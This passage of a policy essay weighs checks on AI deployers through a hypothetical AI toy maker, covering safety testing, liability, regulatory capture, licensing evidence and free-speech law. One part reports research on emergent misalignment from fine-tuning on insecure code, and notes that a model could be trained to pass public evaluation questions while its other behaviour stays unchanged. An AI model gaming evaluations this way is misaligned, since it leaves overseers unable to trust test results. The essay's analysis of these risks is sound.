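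These tests make mistakes too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model tuned to plan data analysis had failed its safety evaluations. The customer then repeated an earlier training run that had passed, using the same dataset and settings, and that model failed too. A reply said OpenAI had issued a fix and the customer could try again in a day or two. This is one person's account, but it shows an advantage of judging products. The customer could rerun the test and show that something was wrong with it, but a firm would find it hard to do the same with a provider's judgment that it seems unfit.

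A provider's general tests, though, check for answers that would be harmful from any chatbot, so they wouldn't protect Bramble's customers from answers that are dangerous only to a child. If Bramble only writes a prompt, there is no new model for OpenAI or Microsoft to check. Somebody would have to test the whole bear, with its prompt and filters, by talking to it as a child would.

The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to find. Suppose the bear says something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000. If 20,000 children each talk to it twice a day, that is about four dangerous conversations a day. A tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one beforehand. Hiring people to hold that many conversations would be expensive, but software could play the child cheaply, with a person reading the suspicious answers. A failure as common as those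 in Common Sense Media's tests would show up almost immediately.

The choice of questions matters as much as the number. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment, on average, on the eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment. Yet a broader test showed that the same models had become more discriminatory. If the questions are public, a firm can also train its model to answer them well without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

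Each way of organising product tests has a different weakness. An app store can review a toy's app before listing it, but Bramble can later change the server that generates the bear's answers. An independent laboratory could certify the bear itself, but Bramble would pay the laboratory, giving it the same reason to be lenient as the company-formation firms that sold shell companies without asking for a passport. The certificate would also have to lapse whenever Bramble changed the prompt or the provider replaced the model. A sensible scheme would let Bramble rerun standard tests after small changes and require a new laboratory test only after large ones.

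### Liability and incident reports

Under liability, Bramble decides what testing to do and has to pay if the bear hurts someone. In principle this is attractive, because Bramble knows its product best and can judge how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose thorough tests cost £20,000 and reduce the chance of a £2 million claim by two percentage points. The tests would save an average of £40,000 in claims, so a firm that expected to pay the full claim would buy them.

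Bramble has only £200,000 in the bank. It can't lose more than that, so the tests save it at most £4,000 on average and it has no financial reason to pay for them. Liability works poorly against small companies for this reason, and worse against a seller that a court can't reach. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay the whole claim and could insist on the tests. The financial part of a fitness test is therefore more useful than it looks, if it checks for insurance instead of wealth.

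Incident reporting is the best way to deal with failures that no test predicted. If one toy maker finds that a new version of a model has begun recommending rooftops, reporting it quickly could warn every other firm that uses the model. Voluntary publicity is a poor substitute, because nobody else can write an article about a failure that only the toy maker has seen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and its entry on the research by Wang and colleagues, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), draws on a published article.

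Parents can't be relied on to report inappropriate responses, since a third of the polled parents whose children used AI toys weren't sure whether the toy had given any. The maker would have to search its own records, and even that can miss harmful responses. In one test, Bondu responded well to statements about self-harm and alerted the parent, but it then gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without another alert.

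### The reply from supporters of fitness tests

Supporters of fitness tests can accept most of this and say that it helps their case. A competent firm checks its data, talks to its toy bear for thousands of hours and stops selling it when something goes wrong, so an examiner who selects competent firms also gets safer products.

Some research suggests that a deployer who knows the right precautions could avoid much of the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was still well behaved. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, slower training removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. But when they trained models on reckless medical advice, stopping early never avoided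 the misalignment without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeTune* that whoever tunes a model is usually in the best position to find and repair the damage tuning causes. They also describe more than thirty repair methods, but researchers have tested these in incompatible ways, so even a conscientious firm can't be sure which to use. As knowledge of the damage and how to repair it spreads, more of the harm that now surprises firms will be the result of carelessness, and a firm's competence will better predict whether its product causes harm.

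Competence is hard to recognise beforehand. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares deployers' qualifications or records with how their products behave, so the link is plausible but unmeasured. An examiner could ask Bramble for its test conversations and repeat some of them. This would be much better evidence than its engineer's CV, but it would mostly test the bear rather than the company.

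Supporters have a better argument about responsibility. Common Sense Media complains that when an AI toy fails, designers, programmers and moderators share the blame and no single person is accountable. A rule could require Bramble to name a director who signs the test results and answers for them. If the director commissioned no tests, a regulator could punish that neglect without proving exactly why the bear said what it did. The director would also have a personal reason to delay a launch, even if the company had too little money to fear a lawsuit.

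Bramble could name such a person without anyone first deciding whether that person was fit. Checking character would still matter in one respect, because most of the test results and incident reports would come from Bramble itself. If a director had previously falsified safety tests, that would be a good reason to turn the company away, even if the bear performed well when tested.

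## Whether vetting protects incumbents

Turning a company away also removes a competitor, so firms already in a market may welcome strict checks for reasons unrelated to safety. A provider could use vetting to keep rivals off its models. Large AI companies could also persuade a government to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

### Stigler's theory and the burden of proof

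In his classic paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own advantage. Established firms have reason to prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that claim a share. By his figures, import quotas on oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses too little to justify learning about the rules, while the industry gains enough to pay for lobbying. Stigler also expected concentrated industries to spend more on lobbying, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

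His best example was trucking. The number of licensed interstate carriers in the United States fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1959, although freight grew enormously. His statistical test was less convincing. He tested whether states licensed 11 occupations earlier where those occupations were larger or more urban. Fewer than half of the results were significant. Those were all in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results were not robust.

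People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people use the term too freely. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute, and then to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. An industry's profiting from a rule doesn't prove capture, because almost every rule benefits somebody. Scholars often cite as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, told a railway president that the new railway commission could be made useful to the railways, but this was a prediction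 and doesn't show what the commission did.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Let B be a rule's benefits to the public, K its costs, and C the further loss caused by the industry's influence. The rule is still worth having if

B − K − C > 0

Suppose that vetting toy makers prevented £10 million of harm a year and cost £4 million. If established toy makers had skewed the test to keep out safe, cheap competitors, and this cost parents £2 million, the government should keep the test but fix it. If this cost parents £7 million, the public would be better off without the test, at least in that form.

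In the same book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think companies now try to weaken rules more often than to use them against competitors. ProMarket (2021) makes a related criticism of Stigler, that his theory does not easily explain why regulation begins when industries so often oppose it.

### What licensing does to prices, entry and quality

The best evidence on entry rules comes from occupational licences, which about one in five American workers hold. States license different jobs, so economists can compare licensed opticians in Texas with unlicensed ones in Louisiana.

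Kleiner and Soltas (2022) use such comparisons in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* to estimate that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%. Research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly finds that licensing cuts labour supply by 17–27%. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value licensed workers more, but only enough to offset 80% of the higher prices. They estimate that licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bear most of this loss, because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training. But states often exempt people already in the trade from new training requirements, so these people get the higher wages without paying for the training.

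Estimates of the effect on prices range from 3% to 13%, according to a summary on Econlib, an economics site. Studies of quality are mostly discouraging:

- Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied an online marketplace for home improvements. Stricter licensing rules went with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.
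- Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, examined 38 occupations and 15 million American business premises. Places with licensing had fewer businesses per person, and licensed industries had larger firms and less self-employment. Customers' ratings were generally no higher and sometimes lower.
- An Obama administration report, quoted by the Mackinac Center, found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of 12 studies.

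The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, asked florists to judge bouquets without telling them the purpose of the study. The institute's *Prior Research Findings* reports that arrangements by licensed florists in Louisiana scored no better than those by unlicensed florists in Texas.

The results of licensing look better for dangerous work, though, than for floristry, where bad work doesn't injure anyone. Econlib's summary mentions some benefits from licensing doctors and midwives at the turn of the twentieth century. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that licences raise what customers are willing to pay by about 50% in occupations that every state licenses, enough to justify the cost. They can't test this directly because no state lets unlicensed people practise medicine.

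Their method also leaves out harm to third parties and customers' mistakes about quality. Both matter for Bramble, because parents buy the bear but children talk to it. Customer ratings have the same weakness. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to license makers of invoice readers, but it shows much less about toys.

Even a justified licence can protect incumbents. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes research showing that the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at MD-granting medical schools grew by only 34%. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.8. The blog describes the alliance behind many licences as one of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who supported restrictions on alcohol on moral grounds and the bootleggers who supported them because they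 were good for business. Child-safety groups and established toy makers could form a similar alliance in favour of a strict test.

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found evidence in 150 years of licensing laws that states acted both to protect customers and to protect existing practitioners from competition. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes could seriously hurt customers, but they were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration increased competition in it. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association.

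They found that more than half of the state schemes that began as registration or certification eventually became licences, and that states seldom repealed a licence. Registration only puts people on a list, and certification reserves a job title for qualified people but lets others do the work, so the finding should worry anyone who proposes a mild check for deployers. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* favours certification because it informs customers while restricting competition less. A certificate on Bramble's box could do the same for parents, but established toy makers would then have a reason to lobby for making it compulsory.

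### When the provider is also a competitor

Windsurf makes a programming tool that lets customers choose among several companies' models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut almost all of Windsurf's access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). A few days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason for the cut. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was also short of computing power.

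Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would hurt other companies too. Windsurf's tool also competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, found the decision striking because nobody had confirmed the purchase, so Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. Safety seems to have had nothing to do with the decision, since Windsurf's users could still run Claude inside the tool if they bought their own access.

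Later events support Kaplan's explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, a start-up with its own coding agent, bought Windsurf instead. Claude then became available in Windsurf again. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken competitors to Claude Code, it would have had little reason to supply Cognition. But Windsurf had lost its most important supplier because of a rumour about its future owner.

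This shows what a provider with a stake in the market can do to a deployer, although it wasn't regulatory capture, because Anthropic was a private seller and no public rule was involved. Mandatory vetting by providers would make such conflicts worse in two ways. A provider could describe a commercial refusal as a safety decision, which outsiders would find hard to dispute. It would also learn its competitors' plans, because applicants would have to explain what their product does and who will use it. Anthropic already reviews tools from security companies while selling its own code scanner. Its restrictions on those tools have a sensible safety rationale, but they also limit what competitors can sell, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration matters.

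Even an ordinary identity check can serve a provider's commercial interests. When OpenAI introduced one in 2025, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed protecting OpenAI's intellectual property from theft among the likely reasons, which was a reasonable guess on the analyst's part.

Anthropic's ownership rule more openly combines security and commercial motives. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The second reason is partly commercial, so a sceptic could see the rule as a way to hold back rivals. But Anthropic also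 loses paying customers under the rule, and its later report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests the copying was real.

A published ownership threshold leaves less room for favouritism than a judgement about character, because a company can usually work out in advance which side it falls on. It is also crude. If Bramble's 35% investor were a Chinese company and raised its stake to 51%, Bramble would lose access to Claude even though the bear, the staff and the safeguards had not changed.

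### Who gains from the American framework

Critics have applied a version of Stigler's argument to the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies in advance to improve their chances of becoming "trusted partners" with early access. This is easier for companies that already have lobbyists in Washington. The Just Security article argues that leading AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and would naturally want the government to protect their position.

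That is a plausible motive, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The clearest sign of industry pressure suggests that companies wanted a lighter review. Press reports said that officials had planned a 90-day review, and that shortening it to 30 days was critical to winning over sceptical companies. The framework also reportedly omits open models, which are among the leading providers' cheapest competitors. That would be a strange omission if those providers had designed the framework to block competition. But the text is secret, so outsiders can't rule out other favours to them.

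The risk to deployers is clearer. The companies that got GPT-5.6 early had a head start of only 12 days. But the June order does not limit how long early access can last, and a six-month head start could let a large software company establish a product before smaller rivals had tried the model.

### Costs that fall on small firms

A rule can favour large companies even if nobody intended it to, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose vetting costs a toy maker £30,000 a year in staff time, tests and legal advice. If Bramble sells 2,000 bears a year, that adds £15 to the cost of each, while a company that sells 500,000 toys pays 6p per toy.

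Small developers complained about even a basic identity check. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that began in April 2025, several people reported that their verification link had expired and that the system kept giving them the same one. One had bought credits to try two new models and then couldn't use them. A developer working alone, who wrote "I'm not a big co with leverage or a personal contact", feared that OpenAI might ban the account without a reason and leave customers stranded, and so had looked for alternatives to OpenAI.

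These anecdotes come from people with a reason to post, so they can't be used to estimate how often verification fails. But one post in the thread suggests that customers who spent less lost more if they weren't verified. According to the post, unverified customers in OpenAI's three lower usage tiers couldn't use its new o3 model at all, while those in the top two tiers lost only certain features. Customers move up the tiers largely by spending more.

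Small firms may suffer more if providers decide that checking them isn't worth the trouble. Banks have done this for years, a practice called de-risking. If a bank earns £300 a year from a money-transfer shop but would have to spend £500 on extra checks, it can save money by closing the accounts of every such shop, without finding that any of them broke the law. The Financial Action Task Force, whose standards the banks were trying to meet, said in 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole classes.

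Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that the number of correspondent banks, which make international payments on behalf of other banks, had fallen by about a fifth since 2011, even though the value of payments had risen. Banks withdrew most from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Compliance was one reason, but some of these relationships had also become less profitable. In a 2017 survey commissioned by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers.

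AI providers would have a similar incentive. If Bramble spends £4,000 a year on a model and a proper review costs £3,000, a provider has little reason to risk bad publicity over a dangerous toy bear. It could ban toys altogether, as Google's terms already ban services aimed at children. A toy company that spent £2 million a year could probably negotiate an exception. The more responsibility the law places on providers for their customers' products, the stronger this incentive becomes.

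### Testing the remedies

Published criteria would help small firms most, because a large company can already ask its account manager what the provider wants. They would also make it easier to notice when a provider treats two similar applicants differently. But Louisiana's requirements for florists were also published, and they didn't improve the quality of the bouquets. Each criterion should therefore address a specific harm. A provider could reasonably ask Bramble for records of test conversations, but requiring five years of trading would protect older toy makers from competition without showing whether any company's toy bear was safe.

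Separating the vetting team from sales would reduce the temptation to approve a lucrative customer. To reduce the temptation to refuse a competitor, the provider would also have to separate the vetting team from the people who build its own products and keep applications confidential from them. Even then, both teams would answer to the same chief executive. This separation probably wouldn't have preserved Windsurf's access to Anthropic's models, since one of Anthropic's founders publicly defended the decision to cut it off.

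An independent body would have no competing product to protect, but it would still need money and experts. The large providers have most of both, so Stigler would expect those providers to gain influence over it. Moss and Carpenter list several defences that regulators already use or could adopt, including a diverse group of independent experts, programmes that represent consumers, and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. A body that vets deployers could also reserve seats for small firms and child-safety groups, and publish its approval rates by size of applicant. If it approved 90% of large toy makers and 40% of small ones, it would have to explain the gap, though there might be a legitimate cause, such as better testing by the large firms.

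If every provider recognised the same check, Bramble would pay £3,000 for one review instead of £15,000 for five, and could change providers quickly. Providers could share approvals but not refusals, so that a mistaken refusal by one didn't shut Bramble out everywhere. But one lax examiner could then admit a harmful firm to all five, so somebody would have to audit the examiners. Shared approvals also wouldn't oblige any provider to sell, so Windsurf could have passed the check and still lost access to Claude.

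An appeal would work best for the failures that developers described on OpenAI's forum, because a human reviewer could see that a link had expired or a photograph was blurred. It would help less when a business loses access suddenly. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, and few appeals finish that quickly. A provider should therefore have to keep supplying an existing customer during an appeal unless it has evidence of serious danger. If the customer is a competitor of the provider, someone outside the provider should decide the appeal.

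### Freedom to refuse also favours incumbents

Supporters of vetting can reply that the present system already protects incumbents. Anthropic was free to cut Windsurf off even though nobody required it to vet the company. A provider that can refuse anyone without giving a reason has more power over its competitors than one that must apply published criteria and hear appeals. Large deployers can protect themselves with contracts that guarantee notice and capacity, but a company like Bramble has to accept the standard terms.

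Open sign-up lets almost anyone in but doesn't guarantee that they can stay, which weakens the argument that open sign-up is a free market and vetting is a barrier to it. Competition law can sometimes stop a dominant company from refusing to deal with a rival, but cases are slow, and a provider with several strong competitors may not count as dominant.

However, the reply supports limits on providers' discretion more than it supports vetting. A government could require notice, reasons and an appeal before a provider cut off an existing customer, without requiring any check on new ones. A small deployer would pay nothing for these protections until it needed them, but it would have to pay for a fitness test before it had sold anything. A government that did require vetting for children's products would need the same protections, because providers would otherwise have a public duty to judge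 their competitors without having to explain the results.

Such a law would still have to define a good reason. If it allowed refusals only on safety grounds, Anthropic might have had to keep supplying Windsurf under OpenAI's ownership, helping its largest competitor sell a better coding tool. If it allowed commercial reasons too, a provider could refuse any deployer whose success threatened its own products. A reasonable compromise would let a provider refuse a company owned by another model maker if it stated that reason openly and gave several months' notice.

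## Whether vetting restricts free expression

A company like Windsurf loses sales if a provider refuses it a model. If the refused business makes a chatbot, the public may also lose something it could have read or heard. A newspaper can use a chatbot to answer questions from its archive, and a campaign group can use one to argue against a new motorway. Other deployers use them to advise people about debt, write satire or recite scripture. Requiring each of these deployers to prove its good character before it can use a model looks a lot like requiring a licence to publish.

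This objection applies when somebody decides in advance who may speak, not to every rule about chatbots. It is most serious when that person has wide discretion and judges the speaker instead of the words. England licensed printing in this way until 1695, and Ofcom still licenses broadcasters.

Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued on a panel published by NetCaucus (2026) that an AI model is a tool of speech, and that a state violates press freedom if it singles out newspapers' ink and paper for tax. The comparison is reasonable, but a campaign group refused by one provider is hurt much less than a newspaper that loses all its paper, because the group could still print leaflets or use an open-weight model.

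### Permission before speaking

In American law, a requirement to get permission before speaking is called a prior restraint, and courts treat it with more suspicion than punishment afterwards. Somebody who faces punishment has at least spoken, and the state has to prove its case. A censor can suppress speech just by being slow to decide, and applicants may tone down what they say to avoid trouble.

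Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature in Griffin, Georgia, where an ordinance required the city manager's written permission to distribute literature of any kind. The ordinance set no criteria for refusal. Lovell had not asked for permission, and a local court gave her a $50 fine or 50 days in jail. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the ordinance invalid because it "strikes at the very foundation of the freedom of the press". Lovell didn't have to show that the city manager would have refused her.

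A publisher's bad record doesn't remove this protection. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court overturned an order that stopped a scandal sheet from publishing similar material, although its past issues had been viciously antisemitic. Victims could sue over particular articles, but the state could not close the paper for what it had already printed. This is a serious problem for a fitness test, which uses past conduct to decide who may operate.

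The court does allow some permission schemes. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may require people to submit films in advance only if it provides three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
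- Any restraint before a court rules must be as short as possible and only preserve the existing situation.
- A court must reach a final decision promptly.

Freedman's case shows why speed matters. It took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to the Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

Permit rules need fewer safeguards when officials do not consider the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court upheld a rule that groups of more than 50 needed a permit to gather in a park. The city had to decide within 28 days, could refuse only on listed grounds, such as an earlier booking, and had to explain any refusal. The court did not require the full *Freedman* procedure because the permit did not depend on what people would say.

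A government check on deployers would therefore be easier to defend if it ignored what their chatbots say and left officials little discretion. Confirming a company's registration number meets both conditions, but deciding whether a campaign group is a "responsible" chatbot operator would require officials to use their own judgement and let them consider what the chatbot says.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic that courts would accept a requirement for government approval of AI models. They think it would probably stand as an administrative prior restraint, with procedures to protect the developer, even if the First Amendment covers models or their output. But they are discussing the release of models, and they doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, since people don't communicate ideas through billions of numbers. A deployer's system prompt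 is ordinary language that a person wrote, so courts might examine a licence for deployers more strictly.

### Why broadcasters need licences

American courts have allowed the government to license broadcasters because radio frequencies are scarce. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld an FCC order requiring a Pennsylvania station to give a writer free airtime to reply after one of its programmes attacked him. The Court reasoned that because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, nobody had a right to a licence, and the government could require those who got one to serve the public.

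Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out that the court refused to extend this reasoning to newspapers or the internet. AI models aren't scarce in the way broadcast frequencies are, though someone might reply that frontier providers are scarce, because there are only a few. The court rejected a similar argument about cable television in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), because broadcasting's special treatment rested on the physical limits of the spectrum, not on market concentration.

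Another broadcasting case, *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), fits Bramble better. The court let the FCC act against a radio station that had broadcast a comedian's swearing in the afternoon, partly because even children too young to read could hear it. Children that young can also hear a talking bear. But the FCC acted after the broadcast, so the case supports rules about what a toy says to children more than it supports requiring a licence to make one. In 1997 the court declined to apply *Pacifica* to the internet, because people seldom come across indecent material online by accident. A child who asks a bear about knives isn't looking for indecent material, so that distinction may not help a toy maker much.

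### When the state licenses deployers

A state that licensed deployers directly would have to satisfy the rules on prior restraint, at least if their chatbots produce speech. It could not use the licence to favour some opinions. If it refused a licence because of a chatbot's message, it would normally have to show that the refusal served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary.

A registration scheme can become an ideological test without a new law. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began requiring public generative-AI services to register and undergo security assessments in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". American courts would block an explicit requirement of this kind, but they would find it harder to deal with an examiner who disliked an applicant's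 politics and cited a lack of detail in its safety plan instead.

European law gives governments more freedom to restrict expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasting, television and cinema companies. Other restrictions on expression must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and be proportionate to it. A European court would ask how much harm a licence for deployers prevents, how much speech it burdens and whether a milder measure would work. It would probably accept a check on talking toys more readily than a check on political chatbots.

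Proportionality still rules out unexplained refusals. In *Glas Nadezhda and Elenkov v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that Bulgaria had violated Article 10 in denying a Christian radio station a licence. The Bulgarian authority had not given proper reasons, and the country's courts had declined to review its judgement. On this point, the American and European approaches lead to much the same safeguards.

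### When officials lean on providers

An official can also stop a deployer from using a model by pressuring the provider. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they can't punish its views by using regulatory power to coerce those companies.

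By the same reasoning, an official could not lawfully threaten to investigate OpenAI to make it cut off a chatbot that criticised deportations. Such pressure is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts, but lost because they couldn't connect particular removals to the officials. OpenAI gives no details of individual decisions, so a deployer it refused might never suspect that an official was involved. Damages may also be hard to win, as an appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from paying them.

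Anthropic had better evidence when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon had complained in its own records of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", according to Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against the company and said they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". The judge noted that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and put it through security vetting before the dispute became public. Passing that vetting evidently didn't protect the company once officials were angry with it. A small deployer would be less likely to have such records or the money to sue.

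### When a provider refuses by itself

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a deployer can't use it to challenge a provider's own decision. Anthropic, for example, can generally refuse to serve a lawful campaign group it dislikes if it has promised the group nothing and no other law, such as one against discrimination, forbids the refusal.

The provider may even have a constitutional right to refuse a customer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to carry. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies this to AI companies' choices about training data, goals and guardrails. A provider whose model composes the deployer's replies has a stronger claim than a cloud company that only rents out servers. But *Moody* limits the right to companies that are themselves engaged in expression, so a provider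 would have trouble using it to defend refusing a customer whose invoice reader competes with the provider's own.

This complicates proposals for a duty to serve. A state could probably require notice and a hearing before a provider ends a contract. But if the state required Anthropic to let its model argue for causes that Anthropic rejects, the company could say that the state was forcing it to speak.

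The EU places more limits on how private companies refuse service. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. It is unclear whether all of these duties apply to a provider that sells access to a model through an API.

### Whether a model's output is speech

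Much of this assumes that chatbot output counts as speech, which American courts have not settled. The first major case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot. His mother sued the maker, Character Technologies, which argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a human has really made an expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI.

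Conway left open whether the First Amendment applies. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Setzer's mother, overstates the decision by presenting it as a ruling that the amendment doesn't apply. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Other courts have avoided the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge dismissed a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had falsely called him an embezzler. She applied ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment's protection for statements about public figures. Dobson Santiago reads this as treating the output like a publisher's speech, though the judge didn't say that it was. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment as a defence in a lawsuit over a shooting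 at Florida State University, where a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes the defence.

Minnesota banned companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo didn't, and xAI sued on free-speech grounds. A district judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. In October 2026, the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order therefore doesn't show whether the court accepted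 xAI's free-speech argument.

People who deny that a model's output is speech usually argue that the model predicts likely words without intending to communicate, and that nobody intends any particular sentence. Their opponents mostly accept that a model has no rights and rely instead on the rights of the people who use it. Dobson Santiago cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which Americans won the right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. The readers had this right even though the foreign governments that sent the propaganda might have had none. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

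The listeners' argument is more convincing, and deployers can add a free-speech claim of their own. If a campaign group writes a system prompt telling a model to argue against a motorway, people have chosen that message, even if the model generates the words. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology also counted deployers among those with free-speech interests on the NetCaucus panel. Bramble would have a weaker free-speech claim over the bear's explanation of how to light matches, because nobody at the company intended it. Courts may protect a deployer's deliberate messages more strongly than outputs it didn't intend, which would leave room for most safety rules.

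### How gatekeepers have used their power

The FCC's treatment of broadcasters shows how a licence can affect speech even if nobody revokes it. In January 2025, its outgoing chair dismissed complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations over their political coverage, saying the FCC shouldn't police speech for the president. Her successor, Brendan Carr, revived the complaints within days.

That September the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on the politics surrounding the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said in an interview that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and mentioned the public-interest duties that come with a broadcasting licence. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC-affiliated stations, announced that it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar, which was seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, denied that the FCC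 had influenced its decision. Kimmel returned to ABC within a week, after a public outcry.

One prominent episode doesn't show how often regulators misuse licences, and the outcry succeeded partly because Kimmel was famous. If an official hinted that a provider should drop a small satirical chatbot, few people would notice. A regulator can also pressure a company whenever it has to make a decision the company cares about, and licensing thousands of deployers would create thousands of these decisions.

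Private gatekeepers can remove lawful material without any government pressure. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to act against games depicting rape and incest. In July 2025 the game shop Steam banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed a number of sexual games. The smaller shop itch.io then hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, including works nobody had complained about, because it feared losing the ability to take payments.

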